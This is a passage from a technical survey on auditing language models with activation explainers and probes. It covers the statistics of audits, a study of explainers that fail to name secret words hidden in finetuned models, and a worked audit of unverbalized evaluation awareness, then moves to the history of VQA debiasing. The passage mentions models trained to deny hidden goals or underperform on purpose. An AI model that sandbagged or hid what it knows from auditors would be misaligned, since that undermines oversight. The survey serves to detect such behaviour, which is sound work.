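*Excess Separability* points out that a probe's failure shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at that layer and token. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested models trained to deny a hidden goal. Its probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, scoring 0.63, while an Activation Oracle scored 0.80 on that model. The comparison is uneven because the oracle received all 64 layers at every token, while the probe received six layers over the last two messages. Still, someone who ran only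 the probe might have concluded that there was little to find in the activations.

When the probe and the explainer have similar inputs, a sound probe score is a reasonable target for the explainer. Bauer and colleagues report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that explainers with extra training on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

### Default answers and misplaced thresholds

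An explainer can respond to the activation and still give the same answer every time. For a yes-or-no question q, write the margin between the two answers as

m(h) = log p(Yes | q, h) − log p(No | q, h)

The explainer's preferred answer is "Yes" when m(h) is above zero. Suppose m(h) is −1 and −2 for two sycophantic examples, and −3 and −4 for two ordinary ones. The explainer answers "No" all four times, so its accuracy is 50%. Its AUC is 1, because both sycophantic examples rank above both ordinary ones.

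Adding a constant to every margin can change the answers but not the order of the margins, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. If the margins have the same distribution in both groups, the AUC is 0.5 and changing the threshold will not help. Accuracy near 50% with a high AUC therefore indicates a misplaced threshold rather than missing information.

The sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is an example. The original Activation Oracle tended to answer "No", so its accuracy was 0.50 despite an AUC of 0.83. If the margins in each group followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 75%, but researchers would need separate labelled examples to choose it. An auditor with one conversation and no labelled examples can't set the threshold this way, and will only see the answer "No".

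Bauer and colleagues also found that the wording of the question affects AUC less than it affects accuracy. AUC is still best calculated separately for each wording, because each wording may shift the margins by a different constant.

They regard the near-chance scores of Jakkli and colleagues as largely a result of the same default. But those scores were AUCs too, and a constant preference for "No" can't lower an AUC calculated from margins. It can do so if the calculation uses the final answers. With only two possible scores, the formula becomes

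AUC = ½ + ½ (share of positives answered "Yes" − share of negatives answered "Yes")

This equals 0.5 for an explainer that always answers "No". The post doesn't specify which version Jakkli and colleagues used. Both tests draw on Scruples, but Jakkli and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, 20 prompts and several questions about the user's influence, while Bauer and colleagues appear to have used Qwen3-8B and their own test items. The gap between 0.60 and 0.83 therefore can't be attributed to the scoring method alone.

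A high AUC doesn't show how the explainer got the information. If sycophantic responses differ from ordinary ones in their text, text inversion could also produce an AUC of 0.83.

Open-ended answers can have defaults too, such as "the number 10" in the arithmetic experiment. For the problem whose answer was 138, a researcher could compare the probability the tool gives "138" when it reads that problem's activation with the probability when it reads activations from other problems. If right answers are consistently more likely with their own activations, the tool is using some information from the activations, even though it always answers "10".

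When a question names its options, their order can create a default answer. Suppose the explainer's score for "evaluation" over "deployment" is c + b when the question names evaluation first and c − b when it names evaluation second. The average of the two scores is c, the preference with the effect of order removed, and half their difference is b, the effect of order.

*AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a version for any number of options. The researcher rotates the list until each option has been in every position once, then averages each option's log-probabilities. This cancels the bias exactly if the bias depends only on position. In practice, some bias may remain because the options also influence one another. After averaging, reversing the list still changed 14% of answers on one classification task and 18% on another.

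Kirin's study shows how large an order effect can be. A small network compared the activations of two replies and picked the preferred one in 94.9% of pairs when that reply came first, but in only 19.2% when it came second. In three quarters of the pairs, it picked whichever reply came first in both orders. Training the network with random orders had not prevented this bias. Averaging the scores from both orders gave 64.7% accuracy. Showing each pair once in a random order would have given 57.1%, because the bias would still have decided many pairs.

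In the study of evaluation awareness, the explainer's added training seems to have contributed little. When the researchers chose the best of 18 combinations of question, order and layer for each model, the median AUC over the four benchmarks was 0.63 for the trained explainer and 0.58 for the same model with the added training switched off. The gap was larger when the untrained model used the trained explainer's best combination, which gave it a median of 0.36. But an AUC well below 0.5 means that the scores contain information about the examples and rank them the wrong way round. On BBH, the untrained model scored 0.20 with that combination, so reversing its ranking would give 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the trained explainer.

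### When an explainer stops naming a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* applies all three checks to one failure. The researchers made Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). Some versions gave hints about their word, and others refused to discuss it. They then trained a separate explainer on activations from each version, and one more on activations from the unmodified Qwen3-8B. All the explainers started from the unmodified model and had the same training questions.

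At test time, the target responded to prompts that asked for a hint, tried to extract the secret or changed the subject. The explainer received activations from the response and had to name the secret word. The table covers targets that gave hints and were trained only on Taboo data. It compares the exact-word scores given earlier with a looser score that also accepts closely associated words.

| The explainer trained on activations from | Exact word (%) | Exact word or a close associate (%) |
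|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model | 94 | 99 |
| A model with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| A model with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

The explainer trained on the "leaf" model was the worst at reading that model. On targets that refused to discuss their word, all the explainers did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

The words were in the activations. Probes identified them with over 98% accuracy at every layer tested, but this figure is less informative than it looks because activations from the same fine-tuned models were in both the training and test data. The probes may have learned to recognise each model, and they did almost as well when the prompt was "What is 15 times 27?" The researchers acknowledge this, and report that accuracy stayed high when they trained probes on one type of fine-tuned model and tested them on others. The 94% in the table is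 even stronger evidence, because that explainer had not been trained on any of the Taboo models.

To test whether the explainers retained the word, the researchers trained probes on the explainers' own vectors. When the source text was hints, probes at a late layer identified the word about 93% of the time in the explainers trained on Taboo models and 94% in the one trained on the unmodified model. The paper concludes that the failing explainers still represent the word but don't output it.

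However, these probes used averages over the explainer's whole answer, so they may have picked up the words of the answer. An explainer that always wrote "tree" for the "leaf" model would pass this check. According to the paper's appendix, the activations enter the explainer at layer 18, yet the probes were about 98% accurate at layer 4. If the appendix is right, information from the activations could have reached layer 4 only through words the explainer had already written. A cleaner check would use the vectors at the last prompt token, before the answer begins, and test the probe on targets it had not trained on.

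A second experiment gives better evidence. Each explainer consists of Qwen3-8B plus a small set of trained weights in each of its 36 layers. The researchers switched off these added weights in blocks of six layers while keeping the rest, using 20 hints per word. The table shows the probability that each explainer gave to the secret word of the model it had trained on, calculated from the paper's baseline values and ratios.

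| Word | All added weights on | Layers 12–17 off | Layers 18–23 off | Layers 30–35 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| flag | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| leaf | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| moon | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| wave | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Switching off layers 18–23 made the right word 1.5 to 3 times as likely, so the explainers must still have been receiving usable information about it. The recovery was partial, since the probability of "leaf" was still only 29%. Switching off the first six layers reduced the probability of every word to almost zero, presumably because the explainer needs those weights to read activations at all.

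The researchers tested each explainer only on its own word, so we can't tell whether the weights in layers 12–23 make all secret words harder to name or just that one.

When the target with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", gave hints, the explainer trained on the unmodified model gave "leaf" a probability of 6% and "moon" 32%. The "leaf" explainer gave them 1% and 24%, and the "moon" explainer 7% and 14%. Compared with the first explainer, each of these two had its largest drop, proportionally, on its own word. The paper describes the two as showing opposite preferences, but both gave "moon" a higher probability than "leaf".

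Looking for low confidence doesn't detect the problem. In one comparison on the "leaf" model, the "leaf" explainer gave its top word an average probability of 86% but gave "leaf" only 28%. The explainer trained on the unmodified model gave its top word 80% and "leaf" 63%.

The paper doesn't establish why the blind spot develops. One possibility is that nearly all of the "leaf" model's activations contain a trace of "leaf", while almost none of the training answers involve leaves. An explainer could then lower its training loss by treating the trace as background. The explainers started from the unmodified model, so they can't have inherited a tendency toward secrecy from the target's weights.

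These results all come from one base model and five artificial secrets, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are. Explainers normally train on an unmodified model, and the one that did so here recovered the secrets well. The risk is greater when auditors suspect a model but have no earlier version of it, because they may then train the explainer on activations that already contain the hidden information.

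## An audit worked through with numbers

Auditors often want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because that suspicion may change its behavior. Anthropic found explanations such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" when Claude had voiced no suspicion. Suppose an auditor asks an explainer directly, "Does the model think it is being tested?" The audit below and its counts are invented.

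### From counts to a significance test

The auditor needs cases with known correct answers. One possible source is a target model like the one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which marks evaluations with the symbol §. The symbol seems to depend on how the model represents its situation. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of replies on every dataset tested, including one where it otherwise appeared in 99.7%.

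With such a target, the auditor collects 200 complementary pairs of activations. In each pair, the probed words are the same but follow different passages, and the target's reply contains the symbol in only one of the two cases. The right answer is "yes" for the activation from that case and "no" for the other.

| The explainer's answers to a pair | Pairs | Right answers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 2 |
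| "No" to both | 150 | 1 |
| "Yes" to both | 12 | 1 |
| Both reversed | 8 | 0 |

Three figures follow directly from the table:

item accuracy = (2 × 30 + 150 + 12) / 400 = 55.5%

pairs fully right = 30 / 200 = 15%

pairs in which the answer changed = (30 + 8) / 200 = 19%

The 15% means little unless it is compared with what guessing would score. This explainer says "yes" to 62 of the 400 items, or 15.5%. If it said "yes" at that rate but at random, it would get both items right in 0.155 × 0.845 = 13% of pairs, or about 26 of them. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) warns against inferring that chance is 25% from the fact that each pair has two yes-or-no answers. A system that tends to give opposite answers within a pair can get both right up to half the time by luck. Sion had planned to use 25% as the threshold in an experiment on matched pairs, but dropped that threshold after simulations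 showed this problem.

Random answers have no preferred direction, however. An explainer that said "yes" at random would also reverse about 26 pairs, whereas this one reversed only 8. The exact sign test measures how surprising that imbalance is. If the activations had no bearing on the answer, each of the 38 pairs with a changed answer would be equally likely to be right or reversed, like a coin flip. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 8 is

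p = 2 × [C(38, 0) + C(38, 1) + … + C(38, 8)] / 2³⁸ ≈ 0.0005

where C(38, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 38. The other 162 pairs don't enter the calculation. If the pairs are independent of one another, the explainer is almost certainly using something in the activations.

A small p-value doesn't show that the effect is large. For that, the auditor can work out how often the explainer says "yes" in each kind of case:

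hit rate = (30 + 12) / 200 = 21%

false-alarm rate = (12 + 8) / 200 = 10%

The explainer misses 79% of the cases in which the target suspects a test. The gap between the two rates is 11 percentage points. Its margin of error comes from scoring each pair +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are reversed and 0 if the answer didn't change. The average score is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.030, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 17 points.

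### Why always answering "no" does better

Now suppose the auditor uses the explainer on 500 ordinary conversations, and the target suspects a test in 100 of them. If the same two rates hold, the explainer is right in 21 of those 100 conversations and 360 of the other 400. That total of 381 is lower than the 400 it would get right by always answering "no".

This can happen even though the explainer does read something from the activations, because 40 of its 61 "yes" answers in these conversations are wrong. Changing all 61 to "no" would lose 21 right answers and gain 40.

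A "yes" still raises the probability that the target suspects a test from 20% to 34% (21 out of 61). But a "yes" improves on a constant "no" only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and 34% is below half. On the pairs, where half the right answers were "yes", a "yes" raised the probability from 50% to 68%. With these rates, the explainer beats the better of the two constant answers only when the target suspects a test in about 32 to 53% of cases.

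The explainer could therefore help an auditor decide which transcripts to read, even though it can't sort them reliably. The target suspects a test in 21 of the 61 flagged conversations, compared with about 12 in 61 picked at random. A different threshold for "yes" might also help if the explainer ranks the cases well, which its AUC would show.

Error rates matter just as much when a tool is used to estimate how common suspicion is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports an evaluation-awareness score of 6 or more out of 10 for 43% of audit transcripts, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The scores come from a judge model, based on an investigation with interpretability tools, and 6 or more means that the awareness shaped something the model did. cheema argues that the system card leaves the true prevalence unclear.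 If a tool flags a share s of all cases, with hit rate r and false-alarm rate f, the true share is

(s − f) / (r − f)

If a tool has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and it flags 43% of cases, the true share is about 38%. With rates of 60% and 40%, the same 43% implies a true share of only 15%. These rates are made up, but they show how much the true share inferred from a flagged share depends on them.

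### How much information the answers contain

Accuracy counts a shift in probability only if it crosses 50%. Mutual information counts every shift. Let U(p) be the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no outcome whose probability is p:

U(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

On the pairs, the explainer says "yes" 15.5% of the time overall, 21% of the time when that is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. The mutual information between its answer and the truth is

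U(0.155) − ½ [U(0.21) + U(0.10)] = 0.622 − 0.605 = 0.017 bits

Half the right answers are "yes", so learning the right answer would supply 1 bit of information. The explainer's answers supply 1.7% of that. An explainer that ignored the activations would appear to supply about 0.001 bits by chance in a sample this size. On the 500 ordinary conversations, the explainer's answers supply 0.012 of a possible 0.72 bits, even though they are less accurate than always answering "no".

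Researchers who study probes use a related quantity. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as the information that a given kind of predictor, such as a linear classifier, can extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended this to usable information beyond a baseline. Let L(B) be the lowest average loss, −log₂ p(right answer), that this kind of predictor can reach from the baseline input B, and let L(B, h) be the lowest loss it can reach when it also receives the activation h. Then

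usable information beyond B = L(B) − L(B, h)

To estimate how much an activation adds to a baseline, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation together, then subtract the second loss from the first. In the invented audit, the simplest baseline is the question, which is the same for every item. Half the answers are "yes", so the loss from the baseline alone, L(B), is 1 bit.

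This quantity can differ from the 0.017 bits above because a printed answer may leave out much of what the explainer computed. Suppose that in 105 of the 150 pairs where the explainer printed "no" twice, it gave "yes" a higher probability for the activation where "yes" was right than for the other. The printed answers don't show this difference, but a predictor given the probabilities could use it. A predictor given the activations themselves might find still more information.

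Badly chosen probabilities can have the opposite effect. Suppose the explainer gives 90% to every answer it prints. It is right 55.5% of the time, so its average loss is

−0.555 log₂ 0.9 − 0.445 log₂ 0.1 = 1.56 bits

That is 0.56 bits worse than the question alone. By definition, usable information can't be negative, because the best predictor of a given kind can ignore the activation. But an estimate based on one overconfident explainer can be negative, and so can the value for a single item, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. Recalibrating the answers on separate pairs corrects this. Here a "yes" should count as a 68% chance that the target suspects a test, and a "no" as a 47% chance. The loss then falls to 0.983 bits, which recovers the 0.017 bits.

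### Adding the full text to the baseline

So far, the comparison shows only whether the activations add anything to the question. The auditor can make it stricter by including the target's full text in the baseline. Activations can't add mutual information to the text that produced them, but they can add usable information. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted document and its decrypted version contain the same information about the topic, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one.

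Suppose a text reader gets the question and the full text, including the earlier passage, and answers 320 of the 400 items correctly. It says "yes" to 160 of the 200 items whose correct answer is "yes" and to 40 of the 200 whose correct answer is "no". After recalibration, its loss is U(0.2) = 0.72 bits. How much the explainer adds depends on which 62 items it answers "yes" to. The last two columns show two possibilities, both with the same explainer hit rate and false-alarm rate as before.

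| Text reader's answer | Right answer | Items | Explainer says "yes": answers follow the text | Explainer says "yes": answers add to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 160 | 40 | 34 |
| Yes | No | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| No | No | 160 | 10 | 16 |
| **Information beyond the reader's answer** | | | **0.0002 bits** | **0.010 bits** |

When the answers follow the text, the explainer agrees with the reader as often when the reader is wrong as when the reader is right. Of the items to which the reader answers "yes", the explainer answers "yes" to 25%, whether or not that is correct. The explainer's answer therefore adds no information to the reader's, as one would expect if the explainer succeeds through text inversion. When the answers add to the text, the explainer answers "yes" about twice as often when that is correct, whatever the reader answers, and more than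 half of the original 0.017 bits remain after accounting for the reader's answer.

The explainer's accuracy is 24.5 points below the reader's in both columns, so subtracting one accuracy from the other would not reveal how the columns differ. Hewitt and colleagues designed their method for this situation. For example, a network's activations might encode a word's part of speech only in the rare cases where the word itself is ambiguous. A plain comparison of accuracies would rank these activations below the word alone, even though they contain exactly the information the word lacks.

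The choice of method also changed a real result. Hewitt and colleagues measured part-of-speech information in two layers of ELMo. When they subtracted what a probe could learn from the word alone, the earlier layer had 0.20 bits and the later one 0.16. When they also gave the word to the probe that read the layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the later layer's apparent loss was information that the word supplied anyway.

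Sometimes the text alone accounts for all of a probe's performance. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares probes on activations with a text-based substitute on 70 matched pairs of requests. The intervals for all three reported differences in AUC include zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was −0.002 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.003).

### How many pairs are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. For pairs scored +1, 0 or −1, it becomes

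n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate the auditor wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of the pair scores. The z terms come from the normal distribution, and the square of their sum is 7.85 for a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ. In this audit σ² is 0.178, so detecting a gap of 11 points takes about 115 pairs. Detecting a gap half that size takes about 485, if the answer still changes in 19% of pairs.

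A small test may produce too few changed answers to reach significance. With 20 pairs, the explainer would change its answer in about four. Even if all four changes were right, the exact sign test would give p = 0.125. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least six changes, and if there are only six, all of them must be right.

Miller calculates that an ordinary comparison between two models needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, under plausible assumptions. Randomly sampling answers adds noise, which Miller suggests removing by scoring the probability of the right answer where that probability is available. In a simple case, this cuts the variance by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question. Lowering the sampling temperature is not a good substitute, because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance.

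These calculations assume the pairs are independent. Suppose the auditor wrote only 40 scenarios and made five pairs from each by rewording it. If scores within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7. The interval for the gap then widens from 5–17 points to about 1–21, and the p-value of 0.0005 is far too low. This problem is common. Miller recalculated the standard error for DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, and found that grouping related questions tripled it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%.

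Treating each scenario as a single unit solves this problem. Sion averaged the results within each family of related cases before testing for significance. The auditor can likewise average the five pair scores from each scenario, then randomly flip the signs of the 40 averages many times and count how often the resulting overall average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

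McNemar's test compares two systems on the same questions, counting only those that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Its exact version is the same calculation as the sign test. If the 500 ordinary conversations turned out as predicted, the explainer would be right and the constant "no" wrong in 21 cases, and the reverse would be true in 40, which gives p ≈ 0.02. The explainer would be significantly worse than a constant answer on ordinary conversations, even though the pairs show clearly that it uses the activations.

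Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, a paired test, to compare explainers with a text reader. A paired test is usually more sensitive than a comparison of two separate averages, because both systems tend to get the same questions wrong and the test removes that shared variation.

The exact version is too cautious with small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that, at a nominal 5% level, this version's false positive rate barely exceeded 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. In one medical dataset with a split of 16 to 6, this lowered p from 0.053 to 0.035. For the invented split of 30 to 8, it lowers p only from 0.0005 to 0.0003. The auditor should choose the version before seeing the results.

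### Many questions, layers and wordings

An auditor who asks enough questions will get a significant result by luck. If 20 independent questions have no real effect, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 can be as high as 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Li and colleagues also applied, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 questions the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the invented result still passes. The correction can change conclusions. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction.

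Trying several layers and wordings on the same question has the same effect. Suppose the auditor tried five layers with four wordings each on these 200 pairs and reported the best of the 20 combinations. The p-value would still be significant after the correction, but the 11-point gap would probably be an overestimate, because chance probably contributed to the best result. Only new data can correct this. The auditor could collect 300 pairs, choose the layer and wording on 100 of them, and run the chosen combination once on the other 200. All pairs from one scenario should go into the same part.

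*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows two ways to avoid choosing layers on the test labels. The researchers picked the layer for each linear probe using separate labels from the unmodified model. For a method that translates activations into words, they used a range of layers that earlier research had recommended. Sion went further in one experiment, registering the success criterion in advance and evaluating the probe only once, on a sealed test set. The probe failed. It got both members right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's observed choice. If Sion had been free to adjust the probe after seeing this result, a later success would have been much less convincing.

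### What to report

A report on a test like this should include:

- the source of the labels, the number of pairs and the number of independent scenarios
- all four pair counts, from which a reader can recalculate every other pair statistic
- the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the gap between them, with an interval
- the share of "yes" cases expected in real use, and what a constant answer would score there
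- the scores of the blind and text baselines on the same items, and what the explainer adds to the full text
- every question, layer and wording that the researchers tried, and the data they used to choose among them
- the results of a positive control and a negative control

A positive control is a case the explainer should find easy, such as a prompt that openly announces a test. In a negative control, the explainer should find nothing. For its negative controls, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* uses activations from arithmetic and other prompts unrelated to the target's secret word, because an explainer that often names the word on those prompts is probably guessing.

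Null results need the most careful wording. Suppose a second explainer also changes its answer in 38 pairs but gets 20 right and reverses 18. The sign test gives p = 0.87, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from −5 to +7 points, so a real gap of 6 points is compatible with the result. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance what range counts as negligible and then show that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such bounds before testing. In one of Sion's experiments, a probe scored 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18), and the positive controls had passed. Sion still did not conclude that the model lacked the information, since a null result applies only to the method and the cases tested.

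The table gives suggested wording for a strong, a weak and a null result. The figures are invented. The weak result is the main example, assuming that the explainer's answers follow the text.

| Result | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| **Strong** | "The explainer answered both items correctly in 150 of 200 pairs and reversed 5. Adding its answers to the full text reduced the loss from 0.72 to 0.44 bits (95% interval for the reduction: 0.20 to 0.36). On cases like these, it reports something about the target that our text reader misses." |
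| **Weak** | "The answers depend on the activations (30 pairs right, 8 reversed, p = 0.0005), but the explainer detected only 21% of the cases in which the target suspected a test, with 10% false alarms. It added almost nothing to the full text. We would not rely on its answer about a single conversation." |
| **Null** | "We found no evidence that the answers depend on the activations (20 pairs right, 18 reversed, p = 0.87). With this layer and wording, the gap between hits and false alarms could be anywhere from −5 to +7 points. The explainer passed the positive control. The target may still represent the test in a form that this explainer can't read." |

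## How image question-answering systems were trained to rely less on the question

After tests showed that VQA systems often answered from the question rather than the image, researchers tried to train them to rely less on the question. Most of the methods below date from 2018 to 2020 and were tested mainly on VQA-CP, where the most common answer in training is often wrong in the test set. The results are now of historical interest because those systems were small networks that picked from a fixed list of answers, whereas current vision-language models write their answers token by token.

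Many of the experiments use UpDn (short for "bottom-up and top-down attention"), a network that detects objects in an image and weights them by their relevance to the question. Without debiasing, UpDn scores about 40% on VQA-CP v2.

### Training against a question-only branch

A VQA network turns the question into a vector q, then combines q with the image. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a second, smaller network that receives only q. This question-only branch learns to answer as well as it can. Meanwhile, the part of the main network that produces q learns to make the branch fail, by following the branch's gradient in reverse. The main network minimises

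L_VQA − λ L_Q

where L_VQA is its own loss, L_Q is the branch's loss and λ sets the strength of the adversary. If λ is too high, q loses even basic information, such as that "What color" asks for a colour.

A second training term encourages the network to become more certain of the answer once it has the image. Training maximises H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V), the question-only branch's uncertainty about the answer minus the main network's. This difference has the same form as the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), but Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that it isn't a valid estimate, because the two predictions come from separate models that need not be consistent. They use this term to update only the question encoder, because the main network could otherwise increase it by becoming overconfident.

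With both terms, the accuracy of Stacked Attention Networks, an older system, rose from 25.0% to 33.3% on VQA-CP v2. UpDn's accuracy rose only from 39.7% to 41.2%, because it went up by 23 points on yes-or-no questions but down by 11 on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number.

### Training alongside a question-only model

Ensemble methods leave the question vector alone and change how much each example teaches. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a simple model that receives only the type of question, such as "What color is". They then trained the main model together with it. For each answer a, they multiplied the main model's probability p(a) by the simple model's probability b(a) and rescaled the products to sum to 1:

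p̂(a) ∝ p(a) · b(a)

The loss depends on p̂, but only the main model learns from it. At test time, the main model answers alone.

Suppose nine out of ten bananas in the training images are yellow and the rest are green. The simple model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1. At the start of training, the main model gives each answer 0.5.

| Banana | Loss of the main model alone | p̂ of the right answer | Loss with the simple model | Push on the main model |
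|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0.69 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

Each banana pushes the main model towards its right answer with a strength of 1 − p̂(right answer), the size of the gradient on the main model's log-odds. In ordinary training, every banana pushes with a strength of 0.5, so the nine yellow ones push towards "yellow" with a total of 4.5 and the green one pushes towards "green" with 0.5. With the simple model, the totals are 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 towards "yellow" and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 towards "green". These cancel out, so the main model can't lower its loss further by learning that bananas are usually yellow, only by telling the bananas apart in the images.

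However, a system can raise its VQA-CP score just by losing the preference. If nine out of ten bananas in the test are green, always answering "yellow" scores 10%, while choosing between "yellow" and "green" at random scores 50%.

On VQA-CP v2, multiplying the probabilities raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%. With this method, the main model can learn to cancel out the simple model's mistakes. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial clue to a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels. When the clue was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the clue suggested, while an unbiased model would have assigned 33%.

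They therefore let the main model learn how far to trust the simple one on each example x:

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) · b(a)^g(x)

where g(x) is never negative. This version scored 48.7%. The main model could still set g(x) to zero and absorb the bias itself, so they added a penalty that discourages this, which brought the score to 52.1%. They chose the strength of the penalty on the test set and acknowledge this as an important caveat.

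RUBi, which Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, developed at about the same time, trains both parts together. A question-only branch produces a number m(q) for each answer, a sigmoid function σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and the result multiplies the main model's score f(v, q) for that answer:

f′(v, q) = f(v, q) · σ(m(q))

In Cadene and colleagues' illustration, the branch reduces the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and increases the loss on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.7% to 44.2% for UpDn and from 38.5% to 47.1% for their own network. As a control, they trained their network without the branch but sampled the questions so that every answer to a given type of question was equally common. This network scored 42.1%, so balancing the answers alone produced over 40% of the gain.

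### Changing the training examples

Other methods create examples that the network should not be able to answer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, removed the part of the image that the answer depends on. For a picture of a man in a green tie and the question "What color is the man's tie?", their method, CSS, removes the tie.

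1. Train the network on the original example.
2. Select the detected objects whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer. Measure how strongly the probability of "green" responds to each one.
3. Take the most influential objects until their combined share of the total influence exceeds 65%, and mask them.
4. Run the network on the masked-out objects alone. If "green" is among its top answers, those objects were enough to answer the question, so remove "green" from the label of the masked image. The new label amounts to "not green".
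5. Train the network on the masked image with the new label.

A second version masks words, such as "tie", instead. With both versions, CSS raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.7% to 41.2%. When Chen, Yan and colleagues added CSS to the best method from Clark and colleagues, accuracy reached 58.95%, about 6.5 points higher than with that method alone.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, used a simpler source of unanswerable examples: random images, as in the penalty that Teney and colleagues tested. For each question Qᵢ with answer Aᵢ, they took an image I′ᵢ from another example and minimised

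L = L_VQA + α · average of P(Aᵢ | Qᵢ, I′ᵢ)

This raised UpDn from 41.5% to 57.6% on VQA-CP v2. Training on a random fifth of the data still gave 52.7%.

The penalty seems to teach the network that an unrelated image doesn't reveal the answer, but that is not quite what it rewards. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" for 90% of its images, and the network gives "yes" a probability of p when the image is unrelated. The average penalty is then

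0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

This penalty is lowest at p = 0, where the network always gives the rare answer, rather than at p = 0.5. The ordinary loss pulls p back towards 0.9. For a network that ignores images and is trained with cross-entropy loss, the two balance at p ≈ 0.70 when α = 1.2, the value Zhu and colleagues chose for that loss, and at p ≈ 0.35 when α = 3. A strong penalty can therefore teach a network to prefer the rare answer without using the image, a strategy that works on VQA-CP.

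### Subtracting the effect of the question

The remaining methods correct for language bias when the system answers. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, treat this bias as the direct effect of the question on the answer and subtract it from the total effect of the question and image. In the simplest form, an answer's corrected score is its score with the image minus its score without the image. They report competitive results on VQA-CP and stable results on VQA v2.

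Contrastive decoding does something similar in current vision-language models, and needs no further training. The model runs twice for every token it writes, and the program combines the results:

z_CD = (1 + α) z − α z⁻

Here z is the list of logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) for every possible next token, given the normal input. The list z⁻ contains the logits for an altered input meant to make the model rely more on learned language patterns. The positive number α sets the strength of the contrast.

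For example, suppose the question is whether a picture contains a dog, and α is 1. If "yes" leads "no" by 1 with the normal image and by 2 with a blurred one, the corrected lead of "yes" is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. If "no" had instead led by 1 with the blurred image, the corrected lead of "yes" would be 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The main versions differ in how they alter the input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, and instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that received the least attention in the model's early layers. These methods usually include a plausibility filter, which discards any token whose original probability is less than a set fraction (often a tenth) of the most likely token's probability.

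### What the gains on VQA-CP were worth

A method that teaches a network to use images should improve accuracy on every kind of question. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by question type, in percent, before and after debiasing. The RUBi row is for the network that Cadene and colleagues designed, and the other rows are for UpDn.

| Method | Overall | Yes or no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
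| Adversary (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 39.7 → 41.2 | 42.3 → 65.5 | 11.9 → 15.5 | 46.1 → 35.5 |
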